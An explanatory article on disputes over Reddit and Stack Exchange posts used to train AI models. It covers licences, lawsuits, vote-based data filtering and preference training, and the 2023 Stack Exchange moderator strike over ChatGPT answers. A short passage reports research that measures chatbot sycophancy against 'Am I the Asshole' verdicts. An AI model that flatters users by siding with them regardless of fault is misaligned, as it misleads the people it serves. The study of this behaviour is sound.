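# Disputes over community forum content as training data for AI models

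## What are the disputes over forum content about?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their abilities from training on very large collections of text. Some of this text comes from online forums, where volunteers ask questions, answer them and vote on one another's posts. Since 2023, the volunteers, the companies that run the forums and the companies that build the models have disputed who may use this writing, on what terms and with whose consent. These disputes have led to a strike, a mass protest by Reddit's users, commercial contracts and two lawsuits by Reddit that were still open in the second half of 2026.

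The disputes centre on two forums, Stack Exchange and Reddit. Stack Exchange is a network of 173 question-and-answer sites, each on its own subject, with over 100 million visitors a month, according to *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025). Its largest site, Stack Overflow, is for programmers, and the company that owns the network, Stack Exchange, Inc., also does business as Stack Overflow. Reddit, owned by Reddit, Inc., hosts hundreds of thousands of discussion communities, or "subreddits", on all sorts of topics. More than 100 million people use it each day, according to *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a summary of one of the lawsuits by the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

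### The four parties

Contributors write, edit and vote on posts, nearly always without pay. They get answers to their own questions and, on Stack Exchange, a public "reputation" score that rises as others vote for their posts. To find out what else they wanted, Wu and colleagues read 2,070 messages on the network's policy forum and interviewed 14 current and former contributors and staff. The oldest and deepest grievance was over governance: contributors felt that the company had stopped giving them a real say in how the network was run and had grown vague about its plans. After AI chatbots arrived, contributors also complained about accuracy, free access and credit. The researchers approached 195 people to get the 14 interviews, and ten of the 14 had spent eight years or more on the network, so the interviews represent committed contributors better than people who posted briefly and left.

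Moderators are contributors who also delete spam, close bad questions and suspend abusive accounts. On Stack Exchange, users gain moderation powers as they earn reputation, and each community also elects a few moderators with wider authority. On Reddit, existing moderators or the company's administrators appoint new ones. Like other contributors, moderators are unpaid. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that Reddit moderators' work in 2020 was worth at least $3.4 million, at the median wage for comparable services. The Stack Exchange moderators in their study asked for better tools and for a say in the rules they had to apply.

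Platform companies supply the servers, the software and some staff. In exchange they receive rights in the posts and can show advertising to visitors. Since 2023 they have also wanted money from AI developers. In the filing for its 2024 share sale, Reddit described its users' posts as "a valuable source of conversation data and knowledge", according to 404 Media. The same week, Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit $60 million a year to train models on the posts. A contract in which an AI developer pays a platform company for access to its content is called a data licensing deal.

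AI developers want large amounts of text written by people. By April 2023, Google and OpenAI had both said that they used Reddit data to train their models, according to Gordon's *Reddit will charge companies and organizations to access its data* (2023). Both have since signed agreements with Reddit. Reddit accuses others, including Anthropic (the developer of Claude) and Perplexity (which runs an AI search engine), of taking posts without one. In return for their posts, contributors get the developers' chatbots, which hurt the platform companies by drawing users away. Programmers who once searched Stack Overflow for a code example now often ask ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, according to heise online's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*.

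### How posts change hands

Developers can get forum posts in several ways. An application programming interface (API) lets software request a site's data in structured form. For example, a program can request the hundred newest questions and receive them with the date, author and score in labelled fields. A data dump is a downloadable copy of all the public posts on a site, which the site's owner publishes at intervals. Scraping means copying web pages in bulk with automated programs, and it doesn't need the owner's cooperation. Many sites have a file, robots.txt, in which the owner tells automated programs what they may visit, but compliance is voluntary. A former moderator told Wu and colleagues that the file stops "the ethical crawlers" and that nothing can be done about the rest.

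Permission to use posts is separate from access to them. When people use a site, they accept a user agreement, a contract that grants the platform company rights in their posts. CC BY-SA, by contrast, is a licence that grants rights to everyone. According to Creative Commons, which publishes the licence, anyone may copy and adapt the work for any purpose, even commercially, as long as they credit the author, link to the licence, indicate any changes and release adaptations under the same licence. The author cannot withdraw the permission from people who keep to these terms. Lawyers disagree about whether training a model triggers these duties.

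Developers then use the text at different stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, in which each forum post is one document among many. Later, developers use preference data to train the model towards responses that people favour. This data consists of pairs of responses to the same request, with one marked better than the other. Two answers to the same forum question can form such a pair if, for example, one has forty votes and the other has none.

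### One answer, four complaints

The disputes involve four complaints that news reports often treat as one: forum posts are used without consent, without credit, and without pay, and AI-written posts come back onto the forum. A single post can give rise to all four.

Suppose that in 2019 a programmer, Ana, answers a question on Stack Overflow about how to remove duplicates from a Python list while keeping the items in order. She gives one line of code, `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`, and warns that it fails if the list contains other lists. Forty people vote for the answer. Somebody edits it to say which versions of Python the code works in. Five years later an AI developer trains a model on a collection that includes the page.

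Ana agreed in 2019 that strangers could reuse her answer, but she was thinking of other programmers, and nobody asked her about AI training. The complaint about consent is that an old permission should not extend to a use she could not have foreseen. Platform companies also complain about a lack of permission, but they mean their own. Reddit alleges that Anthropic broke Reddit's user agreement and interfered with its privacy promises to users, according to Crowell & Moring's law firm alert *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* (2026). Permission matters, for example, when users delete their posts. A Reddit policy of May 2024 bars companies that license its data from using deleted posts, but a scraper who kept a copy has not signed any such agreement.

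The scraping companies answer that the posts were already public. Reddit is suing SerpApi, which sells a tool for scraping Google's search results. In a statement on PR Newswire (2026), SerpApi's founder, Julien Khaleghy, said that Reddit's contributors had posted "publicly, freely, and in good faith", and objected that Reddit now wanted to make money from them. Khaleghy has an interest in the outcome, but it is fair to ask why Reddit's consent should count for more than Ana's.

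The disputes are also about credit. Someone who asks the chatbot Ana's question gets her line of code with no name attached. On Stack Exchange, credit is the main thing an author can demand in return for reuse. The company was already defending it in 2009, when Stack Overflow's *Attribution Required* rebuked websites that republished answers without proper attribution. Recognition is also part of why people write. A former moderator complained to Wu and colleagues that after 15 years of supplying data, contributors were "not even mentioned".

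Pay has been mostly the companies' grievance. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said in 2023 that Reddit did not need to give its value to "some of the largest companies in the world for free", as Gordon reported. Many of the Stack Exchange contributors in the study by Wu and colleagues did not object to the company charging commercial users. They were angry that it had stopped the data dump, which researchers and makers of offline copies relied on. Ana earned nothing from the answer in 2019 and expected nothing, and she is not a party to the partnership Stack Overflow announced with OpenAI in May 2024. A licensing deal can therefore settle a platform company's complaint without resolving Ana's complaints about consent and credit.

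Finally, there are disputes over AI-generated answers posted to forums. A newcomer who wants reputation points might paste in a chatbot's reply to a question like the one Ana answered, without running the code. The reply recommends turning the list into a set, which removes the duplicates but loses the order. A moderator then has to find and remove the post, and if nobody does, the wrong answer may end up in a later model's training data. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers at the end of 2022 because of posts like this. The complaint is about wrong answers rather than ownership, so it would remain even if every developer had asked Ana's permission, credited her and paid her.

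### An open licence and a private one

Ana's position would be different on Reddit. Stack Exchange promoted open reuse from the start. In 2009 the company declared that its content was "intended to be shared and remixed" and offered the data dump as a convenience. A year later, co-founder Joel Spolsky promised in Joel on Software's *Stack Exchange 2.0* (2010) that the content of new sites would be "publically owned under a Creative Commons license". The wording was loose, since authors keep their copyright under such a licence, but contributors took the promise seriously. Stack Exchange's help page *What is the license for the content I post?* places every public post under CC BY-SA: version 2.5 for posts before 8 April 2011, 3.0 from then until 2 May 2018, and 4.0 for posts from that day on, including Ana's answer.

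For years the dumps went to the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, where anyone could download them. In July 2024 the company moved them to its own pages. Downloaders must now declare that they want the file for projects that do not include training a large language model. According to heise online, contributors objected that CC BY-SA forbids extra restrictions. Older copies can't be withdrawn, because some contributors share them from computer to computer so that no single owner can take them down.

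Reddit's contributors also keep the copyright in what they write, as Masnick and Cushing of the technology blog Techdirt point out. But the user agreement gives Reddit permission to use their posts and to pass that permission on to companies it chooses. The public gets no equivalent of CC BY-SA, and the agreement restricts scraping for commercial use. Reddit holds copyright only in the material it wrote, some tens of thousands of posts and comments out of billions, which helps explain why its lawsuits are based on broken contracts and bypassed barriers rather than copyright infringement. The dispute over Reddit is therefore about who may give developers access, while on Stack Exchange developers already have permission and the dispute is about its conditions.

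### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- **28 March 2023:** Stack Exchange, Inc. switches off the job that publishes its data dump, according to a former employee whose account appears in jlericson (2023), in *The data dump diversion*.
- **18 April 2023:** Reddit announces that it will charge large companies for access to its API.
- **29 May 2023:** Stack Exchange, Inc. privately asks moderators to stop acting against suspected AI-written posts; the public version of the policy, a day later, differs.
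- **5 June 2023:** Stack Exchange moderators and other contributors go public with a strike, which ends in an agreement on a larger role for them in governance.
- **7 June 2023:** A contributor notices that the June data dump is missing; the company later resumes publication.
- **16 June 2023:** With Reddit's users protesting against the API charges, Huffman says that the company is "not negotiating", as PBS reports.
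- **February 2024:** News of Google's contract with Reddit breaks, and Stack Overflow announces its own collaboration with Google.
- **9 May 2024:** Reddit publishes its policy on public content, including the rule on deleted posts, as Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024) reports.
- **May 2024:** Stack Overflow announces its partnership with OpenAI.
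- **12 July 2024:** Stack Exchange, Inc. announces that it will stop sending data dumps to the Internet Archive.
- **4 June 2025:** Reddit sues Anthropic in a California state court.
- **22 October 2025:** Reddit sues Perplexity, SerpApi and two other scraping companies in New York over posts that they allegedly collected through Google's search results, as Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* reports.
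- **15 December 2025:** In copyright litigation against OpenAI, a New York federal judge rules that ignoring robots.txt does not breach the US ban on bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, as Sookman (2025) explains.
- **30 March 2026:** A federal court returns Reddit's case against Anthropic to the state court; the order settles where the parties will argue, not who wins, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, stresses.
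- **July 2026:** A California federal judge dismisses a similar suit by Google against SerpApi but leaves Google free to refile.
- **31 July 2026:** A New York federal judge allows Reddit's main claims against SerpApi and Perplexity to proceed, as Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* reports.

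## How do forum posts and votes get into AI models?

Developers can train a model on the text of a post like Ana's and separately use the forty votes on it as a judgement of its quality. They have used votes to decide which answers to keep, to pick good pages from the rest of the web, and to teach models which of two replies people prefer. Researchers also test finished models against forum verdicts, and chatbots look up forum posts while they answer. Most of the detailed evidence comes from papers published between 2021 and 2024 and from openly documented models, because the companies behind the best-known chatbots publish little about their training data.

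### Forum text in pretraining

For pretraining, a developer mixes text from several sources and decides how much of each the model will see, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The forums' share is known for a few collections. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection that the research group EleutherAI assembled from 22 sources. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gives the mix Meta used for its first Llama models. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes three trillion tokens of English text released by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection that contains only text in the public domain or under an open licence.

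| Collection | Described by | Forum text | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Gao and colleagues | Stack Exchange | 32.2 GiB | 5.13% of the training mix |
| LLaMA's training data | Touvron and colleagues | Stack Exchange | 78 GB | 2.0% of the training mix |
| Dolma | Soldaini and colleagues | Reddit | 339 GB | 2.9% of all tokens |
| Common Pile | Kandpal and colleagues | Stack Exchange | 103.7 GB, or 89.7 GB after filtering | about 1.4% of the raw text |

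A source's share of the training mix depends on its size and on how often the developer repeats it. Stack Exchange made up 3.9% of the Pile's raw text. Gao and colleagues included it twice for each pass over ordinary web pages, which raised its share to 5.13%, more than three times that of English Wikipedia. Training for LLaMA's larger models made about one pass through Stack Exchange, which still supplied 2% of their 1.4 trillion tokens, or 28 billion tokens of questions and answers.

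These percentages probably understate how much forum text goes into the models. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 67% of LLaMA's training mix, and it can include forum pages that are not counted as Stack Exchange or Reddit text.

Votes already matter at this stage. For each Stack Exchange question, Gao and colleagues kept the three highest-scoring answers, leaving out any with fewer than three upvotes. Touvron and colleagues took the 28 largest sites and sorted the answers to each question from highest to lowest score. LLaMA therefore learned to follow a question with the answer that voters liked best. Ana's answer would have passed both procedures easily. The Pile would have excluded a late reply that pointed out a mistake in her code but had only one vote.

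Soldaini and colleagues took 378 million Reddit posts and comments, written between December 2005 and March 2023, from Pushshift, a public archive of Reddit. They dropped comments with fewer than three votes, reasoning that low scores are more common deep in a thread and in angry exchanges. They also dropped comments shorter than 500 characters, posts that users had deleted or moderators had removed, and everything from 26,123 banned or sexually explicit subreddits. The collection therefore depended on the decisions of unpaid moderators as well as on contributors' writing.

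The same team tested how to lay out a Reddit thread for a model. They trained small models, with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on three versions of the data: whole threads as single documents, strings of comments joined into dialogues, and every post and comment as its own document. The models trained on separate posts and comments did best on the team's tests. The researchers suspected that the artificial formatting of the joined threads hurt the other models' results, but did not test this. They chose the separate version for Dolma, so each Reddit reply is separated from the comment it answers.

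Kandpal and colleagues used 30 sources, including Stack Exchange but not Reddit. They took Stack Exchange questions and answers from copies that users had uploaded to the Internet Archive. They formatted these in the order they appear on the site so that their models would learn how people ask and reply.

### Votes as a filter for the rest of the web

Reddit users' votes have also helped select training text from other websites. To train its 2019 language model, GPT-2, OpenAI needed a large set of decent web pages but had no practical way to read and grade them. It collected pages linked from Reddit posts that had earned at least three "karma", Reddit's name for upvotes minus downvotes. The resulting collection, WebText, consisted of news articles, blogs and other pages whose writers had no say in their inclusion and may never have used Reddit.

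OpenAI did not release WebText, so others recreated it. For the Pile, Gao and colleagues gathered the links from all Reddit posts up to April 2020, added up the scores of the posts that shared each link, and discarded any link with a total below three. The pages behind the remaining links, called OpenWebText2, made up 10.01% of the Pile's training mix, about twice the share of Stack Exchange.

They then trained a classifier, a small program that sorts text into categories, to tell OpenWebText2 pages from ordinary Common Crawl pages, and used its scores to keep about 24% of the crawl. The filtered crawl made up another 18.11% of the Pile. In total, 28% of the Pile consisted of pages selected using Reddit scores, either directly or through a classifier that imitated the selection.

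A more recent filter learned from Reddit answers themselves. *DataComp-LM* (2024) is a benchmark for comparing ways of choosing training data, and its best-known filter works as follows:

1. The researchers collect examples of good text. Some come from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of machine-written instructions and replies. The others are questions from the subreddit "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), where people ask for simple explanations, each with its top-scoring answers.
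2. They collect random web pages as examples of poor text.
3. They train a fast classifier, fastText, to tell the two sets apart by the words and word pairs they contain.
4. The classifier scores every page in a web crawl, and the researchers keep the top-scoring pages, for instance the best tenth.

The filter scores pages on how closely they resemble a good answer on ELI5, not on whether they are true or well written. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that the good examples are mostly instructions and answers, with little that reads like an encyclopedia or a book. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) looked at pages that such a classifier gave a 0% chance of being good, and found that many were well-formed and informative. The paper says the classifier may have learned to treat the format of a news article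 as a sign of poor quality. It looked at odd cases, so it doesn't show how often the filter makes this mistake.

Other developers reused the filter. *GneissWeb* (2025) combined it with a second classifier, whose good examples were synthetic text and pages that a language model had rated as educational. Kandpal and colleagues applied a version adapted from DataComp-LM to their openly licensed web pages, but set the threshold so low that it removed only very noisy text. A collection can therefore contain no Reddit posts and still have been selected partly on the basis of ELI5 readers' votes. The shares in the table above do not measure this influence.

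### Votes as preference data

Preference data is slow and expensive to collect if people have to be recruited to compare replies. Forum votes offer millions of comparisons that people have already made. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested whether training a model on these first would reduce the number of purpose-made comparisons it needed afterwards. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which offered Claude to the public two years later.

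For Stack Exchange, they gave every answer a score:

`score = log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer`

An answer with a negative number of votes scored −1. For other answers, the score was log2(votes + 1), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the answer was accepted. An accepted answer with 30 votes scored 6, since log2(31) is 4.95, which rounds to 5. An answer with 6 votes that was not accepted scored 3, since log2(7) is 2.81. In a training pair, the first answer would be labeled "better" and the second "worse".

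Because of the logarithm, each extra vote counts for less. Any answer with 22 to 44 votes scores 5 before the bonus, so Ana's forty votes would count the same as a competitor's thirty, and the two answers could form a pair only if the asker had accepted one of them. Acceptance raises the score about as much as doubling the votes, although it is one person's opinion.

The researchers made 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange in this way. They made 1.1 million more from a hand-picked list of subreddits, including ELI5, AskHistorians and personalfinance. For these, they matched two comment threads that differed only in the last comment and labeled the one with more upvotes as better. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia, where the "worse" version of a passage was one that an editor had reverted as suspected vandalism.

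A preference model then reads each answer in a pair, together with its question, and gives it a number, the reward r. The training process penalises the model with this loss:

`loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))`

The function σ turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability that the better answer wins. If the better answer's reward is 1 point higher, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If the rewards are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the better answer's reward is 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss, which pushes its rewards into the same order as the votes. The formula doesn't use the size of the gap between vote scores, so a pair with scores of 6 and 3 counts the same as one with 6 and 5.

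Askell and colleagues then trained the models on small sets of comparisons for other tasks, such as judging summaries, choosing a sensible continuation of a story and answering questions about ethics. With only 500 comparisons for the new task, models above roughly one billion parameters were noticeably more accurate if they had first learned from the forum and Wikipedia pairs, while smaller models gained little. The benefit also shrank as the number of purpose-made comparisons grew, as one would expect if votes are a substitute for them.

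Two further findings suggest that the ranking itself was a rough guide. The researchers got better results when, instead of training the model to rank one answer above another, they gave it the simpler task of labelling the better answer good and the worse one bad. The gain in accuracy averaged about five points with 500 later comparisons and two points with 5,000. They attributed this to the model having to unlearn a detailed forum ranking when the next task ranks things differently. They also found that training on the vote comparisons carried over well to other tasks only when the model practised predicting the text of the better answer at the same time. They suspected that a model trained on comparisons alone picks up trivial cues, such as length.

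The same project also used forum text to train a model's conversational behaviour. The researchers had written fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, and they wanted the model to respond as though these came just before each prompt. Half of the text for this training was generic pretraining data, and the other half was Stack Exchange questions with the answers labelled as the assistant's replies.

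### What votes measure and miss

Early answers have longer to collect votes, so an answer posted within minutes can stay ahead of a better one posted the next day simply because more people saw it. The scoring rule that Askell and colleagues describe does not correct for this.

Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues at Stanford designed the Stanford Human Preferences dataset to account for the extra time that earlier comments have to collect votes. It contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, on posts written before 2023 about subjects from cooking to legal advice. The dataset includes a pair only if the comment with the higher score was posted later. For example, a pair qualifies if a comment posted at noon ends with forty votes and one posted three hours earlier ends with ten. If the comment with forty votes had been posted first, its lead might be due to the extra three hours,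 so the dataset would exclude the pair. The dataset also requires a score of at least 10 for the post and 2 for each comment, and excludes comments by moderators and by the person who asked the question.

This removes the advantage of posting early but not the effect of popularity. Reddit shows everyone a comment's score, and people are more likely to upvote a comment that others have already upvoted. The dataset's documentation warns that because of this "herding," the scores may differ from those people would give if they couldn't see each other's votes. A late comment that gets ahead by chance can benefit from herding as much as an early one.

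Votes are also a poor measure of truth. The Stanford researchers intended their pairs of comments to show which was more helpful, and they warn that the preferred comment is not necessarily more factual. Most comments cite no sources. AskHistorians is an exception because its moderators expect citations, so the reliability of a vote there depends on the moderators as well as the voters. Stack Exchange has some protection that discussion forums lack, because programmers can run the code in an answer to see whether it works. This helps less when the question is which programming language to learn.

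Reddit's users, whose votes supply the data, are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, according to survey findings cited in the Stanford documentation. Each subreddit also has its own standards. When the researchers trained a model to predict which of two comments voters had preferred, it was right 72% to 73% of the time overall, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 80% between subreddits. The researchers advise against training a model on one subreddit and using it to predict votes on an unrelated one, for example from cooking to cars, because it will perform poorly. This suggests that votes don't measure a single general quality of helpfulness.

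Votes are still useful for training. Anthropic's experiments found that a model that learns from them does better on other tasks. Pairs with a large gap in score are also easier to predict than close ones, which suggests that large gaps are informative. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, a successor dataset with more than a million pairs, draws on Stack Exchange as well as Reddit. A developer who trains on votes still needs another way to check whether the answers are right, because votes teach a model to please the people who happened to vote.

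Meta later relied much less on forum votes. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company collected prompts from human annotators, had the model write 10 to 30 replies to each, and used a reward model to pick the best. It added synthetic text for particular skills and small amounts of human-curated data. Forum votes are not among the main sources the paper lists for this stage.

### Forum verdicts as tests

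On the subreddit "Am I the Asshole", people describe a quarrel and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. The readers' verdicts give researchers human answers to messy moral questions, which are otherwise hard to find. The subreddit supplied material for Commonsense Morality, a test in which a model has to classify an action as acceptable or not.

Researchers have since used such posts to study sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. They give the chatbot posts whose authors the subreddit judged to be at fault, and count how often it sides with the author. The subreddit's verdict serves as a baseline because its readers had no reason to flatter a stranger.

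Like any vote, the subreddit's verdict is an imperfect baseline. If a chatbot is kinder than the subreddit, it may be flattering the user, or the subreddit may be harsh. The test is more convincing when readers were nearly unanimous. It is also more convincing when the chatbot sides with each party when given that party's account, because contradictory verdicts on the same quarrel show a problem whichever side was right.

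Test results are also harder to interpret if a model was trained on the Reddit threads used to test it, because it could reproduce a verdict from memory instead of working it out. In 2021, Askell and colleagues left "Am I the Asshole" out of their Reddit training pairs because it overlapped with Commonsense Morality, one of their tests. Outsiders usually cannot check whether the developer of a commercial chatbot took the same precaution.

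### Posts that chatbots look up

Chatbots can also use a forum post without training on it. When a user asks a question, the chatbot's software searches the web and copies passages from the results into the model's input, and the model writes an answer based on them. Reddit's lawsuit against Perplexity concerns this kind of use.

A chatbot that has just fetched Ana's answer can link to it and name her. A model pretrained on the answer usually cannot, because tracing an output back to the training text that influenced it remains an open research problem, as Kandpal and colleagues point out. Once a post is deleted from the site and from the search engine's copies, the chatbot can no longer find it, but the deletion does not change a model already trained on it. A developer whose chatbot looks posts up also needs continuing access to the forum, since this month's software problems appear only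 in this month's posts.

### What developers disclose now

In 2023 Meta published the exact share of Stack Exchange in LLaMA's training data. According to Soldaini and colleagues, it described the data for the model's successor, Llama 2, only vaguely. They found in 2024 that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their training data, in some cases not even how much there was. Google's and OpenAI's contracts with Reddit show that the companies have access to its content, but not how much weight they give to forum text, whether they use the votes, or at which stage of training they use the data.

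Open research gives a partial picture of current practice. Some of it still uses the old collections. *Towards Efficient LLMs Annealing with Principled Sample Selection* (2026) trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on the Pile, a tenth of which was OpenWebText2. Pages that Reddit users voted for before May 2020 were therefore still being used to train new research models six years later. In *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (2026), Reddit and Stack Exchange each supplied a fifth of the text for the first part of training. Those models had at most 530 million parameters and were built to compare ways of mixing data, so the shares are weak evidence of what commercial chatbots are trained on.

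*Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a much larger open model from the Allen Institute, is a better guide. After pretraining, the developers trained the model on another 100 billion tokens of selected text to strengthen particular skills. Of these, 5.9 billion came from "Reddit To Flashcards", a set of synthetic questions and answers derived from Reddit. The flashcards average about 58 tokens, well below the 500-character minimum that Dolma set for Reddit comments, so the conversion probably keeps some of a post's facts but loses most of its wording.

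## Why did Stack Exchange's moderators strike in 2023, and what did they win?

Forum moderators remove the worst posts, which helps developers who train models on the rest. In June 2023, many of Stack Exchange's moderators stopped doing this work because the company had privately told them to stop suspending users for posting answers that seemed to come from ChatGPT. Two months later, they won back the power to act against such answers, along with promises about consultation and the data dump that have not lasted as well.

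### The ban on ChatGPT answers

In December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Stack Overflow's moderators temporarily banned answers written with it. According to their explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, the answers were often wrong but looked right and took almost no effort to produce. Someone who knew the subject had to read them closely to find the mistakes. People were posting thousands of these answers, and the volunteers who checked posts could not keep up.

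At first the company accepted this. It left the decision to the volunteers who ran each site, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). On Stack Overflow, it published a help page explaining the ban and added a banner pointing to it. It also let moderators there suspend users for 30 days without the usual warning first.

### A private policy and a public one

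On 29 May 2023, staff posted a new policy in a private forum for moderators. Stack Exchange (2023) published the full text two months later. Moderators were to stop using AI detectors as evidence and to stop suspending people for AI-generated content in general. The only proof they could accept was the author's voluntary admission about the post in question. An obvious leftover from ChatGPT, such as a sentence giving its knowledge cutoff, counted as an admission. Moderators also had to ignore or decline reports based on a detector or on intuition. The staff conceded that this left enforcement "in pretty rough shape".

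The next day Philippe Beaudette, the company's vice president of community, published a shorter version. He asked moderators to apply a "very strict standard of evidence" before suspending anyone, and ruled out guesses based on writing style or behaviour. He did not say what evidence would be enough, so contributors could not tell that moderators now needed something close to a confession. Zoe, a Stack Overflow moderator, told the news site DevClass that the public version glossed over the instruction to stop suspending people. The company barred moderators from publishing the private text, which made it hard for them to explain their anger.

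### Were the moderators suspending innocent people?

The company mainly argued that AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, did not work. When staff ran them on Stack Exchange posts from before ChatGPT's release, the detectors wrongly attributed 32% of the posts to ChatGPT, plus or minus six percentage points. Acting whenever either of two detectors flagged a post raised the error rate to about 50%. Requiring several detectors to agree lowered it to about 12%, which the company still thought too high for the number of suspensions that moderators were issuing.

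Moderators largely agreed that the detectors were bad, but denied depending on them. Zoe said that because detectors were unreliable, most of Stack Overflow's methods didn't involve them. But practice varied across the network. The moderators of Server Fault, a site for system administrators, had announced they would look for two signs: several long posts on unrelated subjects in a short time, and a positive score from a particular detector. The company had reason to worry about some sites, even if Zoe was right about the largest one.

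The 32% figure alone does not show how many suspended users were innocent, because that also depends on how many of the tested posts ChatGPT wrote. Suppose a moderator runs a detector on 1,000 posts, of which ChatGPT wrote 100. If the detector catches all 100 and wrongly flags 32% of the other 900, then people wrote 288 of the 388 flagged posts, or 74%. If the moderator instead tests only posts that already look suspicious, and ChatGPT wrote 800 of the 1,000, the detector wrongly flags 64 posts, about 7% of all those it flags. Contributors asked the company for the error rate among actual suspensions, which would have shown how many were mistaken. A moderator also pointed out that detectors give a percentage score, so their error rate depends on the cut-off, and the company had not said which cut-off it used.

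The company also distrusted the moderators' own judgment about which posts were suspicious. It argued that people had learned what ChatGPT "sounds like" partly from the results of faulty detectors. If so, a moderator and a detector could make the same mistake about the same post, and the 7% in the example would be too low.

The company also feared that wrongful suspensions were driving away legitimate contributors when activity on Stack Overflow was already falling. Moderators and their supporters answered that such mistakes were rare and that users could appeal. One critic objected that a newcomer who had been treated unfairly might simply leave. Worse, the later negotiations revealed that appeals were not working as a safeguard, which neither side had understood. Moderators had been sending people with complaints to the company's staff, believing that staff would look into each case. But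 internal guidance told staff almost never to contact a moderator about a decision, so by default they upheld it.

Beaudette's team suggested that moderators could still suspend someone for posting many poor answers, as long as they treated it as a problem of quality and not of AI use. This was little help to volunteers facing hundreds of plausible answers. ChatGPT's answers often got a few upvotes because they looked convincing, so moderators could not rely on votes to identify them. Checking each one required the same expert reading that had overwhelmed the volunteers in December.

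In June Stack Overflow gave moderators the data behind its detector tests and published a summary, but critics remained unconvinced. One contributor disputed the company's estimate that ChatGPT answers had fallen to as few as 10 to 15 a day, and refused to resume work without an apology.

### Were the suspensions biased by country?

The company's most serious charge was that moderators were suspending a disproportionate number of non-native English speakers for AI use. It cited research in which detectors wrongly attributed 45% to 80% of non-native speakers' writing to ChatGPT. It had no record of its users' native languages, so it compared suspensions by country. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their share of participation would imply, compared with 2.7 times for Bangladesh, 1.75 times for India and 0.6 times for the United States. The company blamed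 the detectors and said it did not believe any moderator was consciously biased.

Contributors replied that people in some countries might use ChatGPT more. In Stack Overflow's 2023 survey, 84% of respondents from India used AI tools or planned to, the highest share of any country. However, the survey asked about AI tools in general, and many programmers who use them would never paste an unchecked answer into Stack Overflow. In some places, a good reputation score can also help people get work, which gives them a stronger reason to post answers they did not write.

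Biased detection and heavier use could both have contributed to the gap. To find out how much each contributed, someone would have had to check a sample of suspensions from each country against good evidence of who wrote the posts. Only the company could match suspensions to locations in bulk, and it said it could not share the raw data. The question was still unresolved when the strike ended.

### The letter and the missing data dump

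On 5 June the strikers published an open letter accusing the company of a "near-total prohibition" on moderating AI-generated content. They said this would let false information and plagiarism spread, and that the company had overridden rules communities had made for themselves. They demanded that the company withdraw the policy and publish the private version. They also wanted public discussion before major changes and honesty about the company's relations with its volunteers. More than 1,600 people had signed the letter by the beginning of August, including about 125 of the network's 541 moderators.

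The letter did not mention the data dump because hardly anyone outside the company knew that it had stopped. On 7 June a contributor noticed that the June file was missing. Two days later a recently laid-off database administrator explained that the job that uploaded it had been off since 28 March. *Whither Stack Overflow Archives?* (mjtsai, 2023) quoted the explanation, which included an instruction not to restart the job without senior leadership's approval. The administrator later wrote that the order had come from the chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar.

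Accounts differ on when the company stopped the data dump because it published the dump once a quarter, so switching it off in March had no visible effect until June. Wu and colleagues give March in their text but 7 June in their timeline. The March date also rules out some people's suspicion that the company stopped the dump to punish the strikers.

Jody Bailey, the chief technology officer, said the aim was to protect the data from "being misused by companies building LLMs", DevClass reported. The company was looking for a way to let individuals have the data while keeping it from organisations that wanted to profit from the community's work. The company had a real conflict of interest, because it paid to run the sites while AI developers used the posts for free. But contributors had published under a licence that allows commercial reuse, and many did not want the company to protect them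 from such reuse.

They also had practical objections. Offline copies made from the dump served people without internet access, such as prisoners, and people in remote places such as Antarctica. Some contributors also saw the dump as protection against the company, because a community that wants to move elsewhere needs a copy of what it has written. The moderator David Roberts wrote that members of MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians that the company does not own, had this possibility in mind. The former employee jlericson doubted that charging for data would solve the problem of attribution, because chatbots such as Bing's could already cite their sources.

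The strikers soon made restoring the data dump one of their goals, and it was the first they achieved. A notice on the network's astronomy site, *June 5 strike who what when why and how to join*, listed it as a demand, then marked it as done during the strike.

### How the strike put pressure on the company

When moderators stop work, the posts that users report pile up. A moderator told Wu and colleagues that most sites could cope with five days without moderation, but that Stack Overflow's queues would fill immediately. According to an early count in Tech Newsday's *Stack Overflow moderators strike over limited authority to remove AI-generated content*, 15 of the site's 24 moderators joined the strike, leaving the other nine with more reports to handle.

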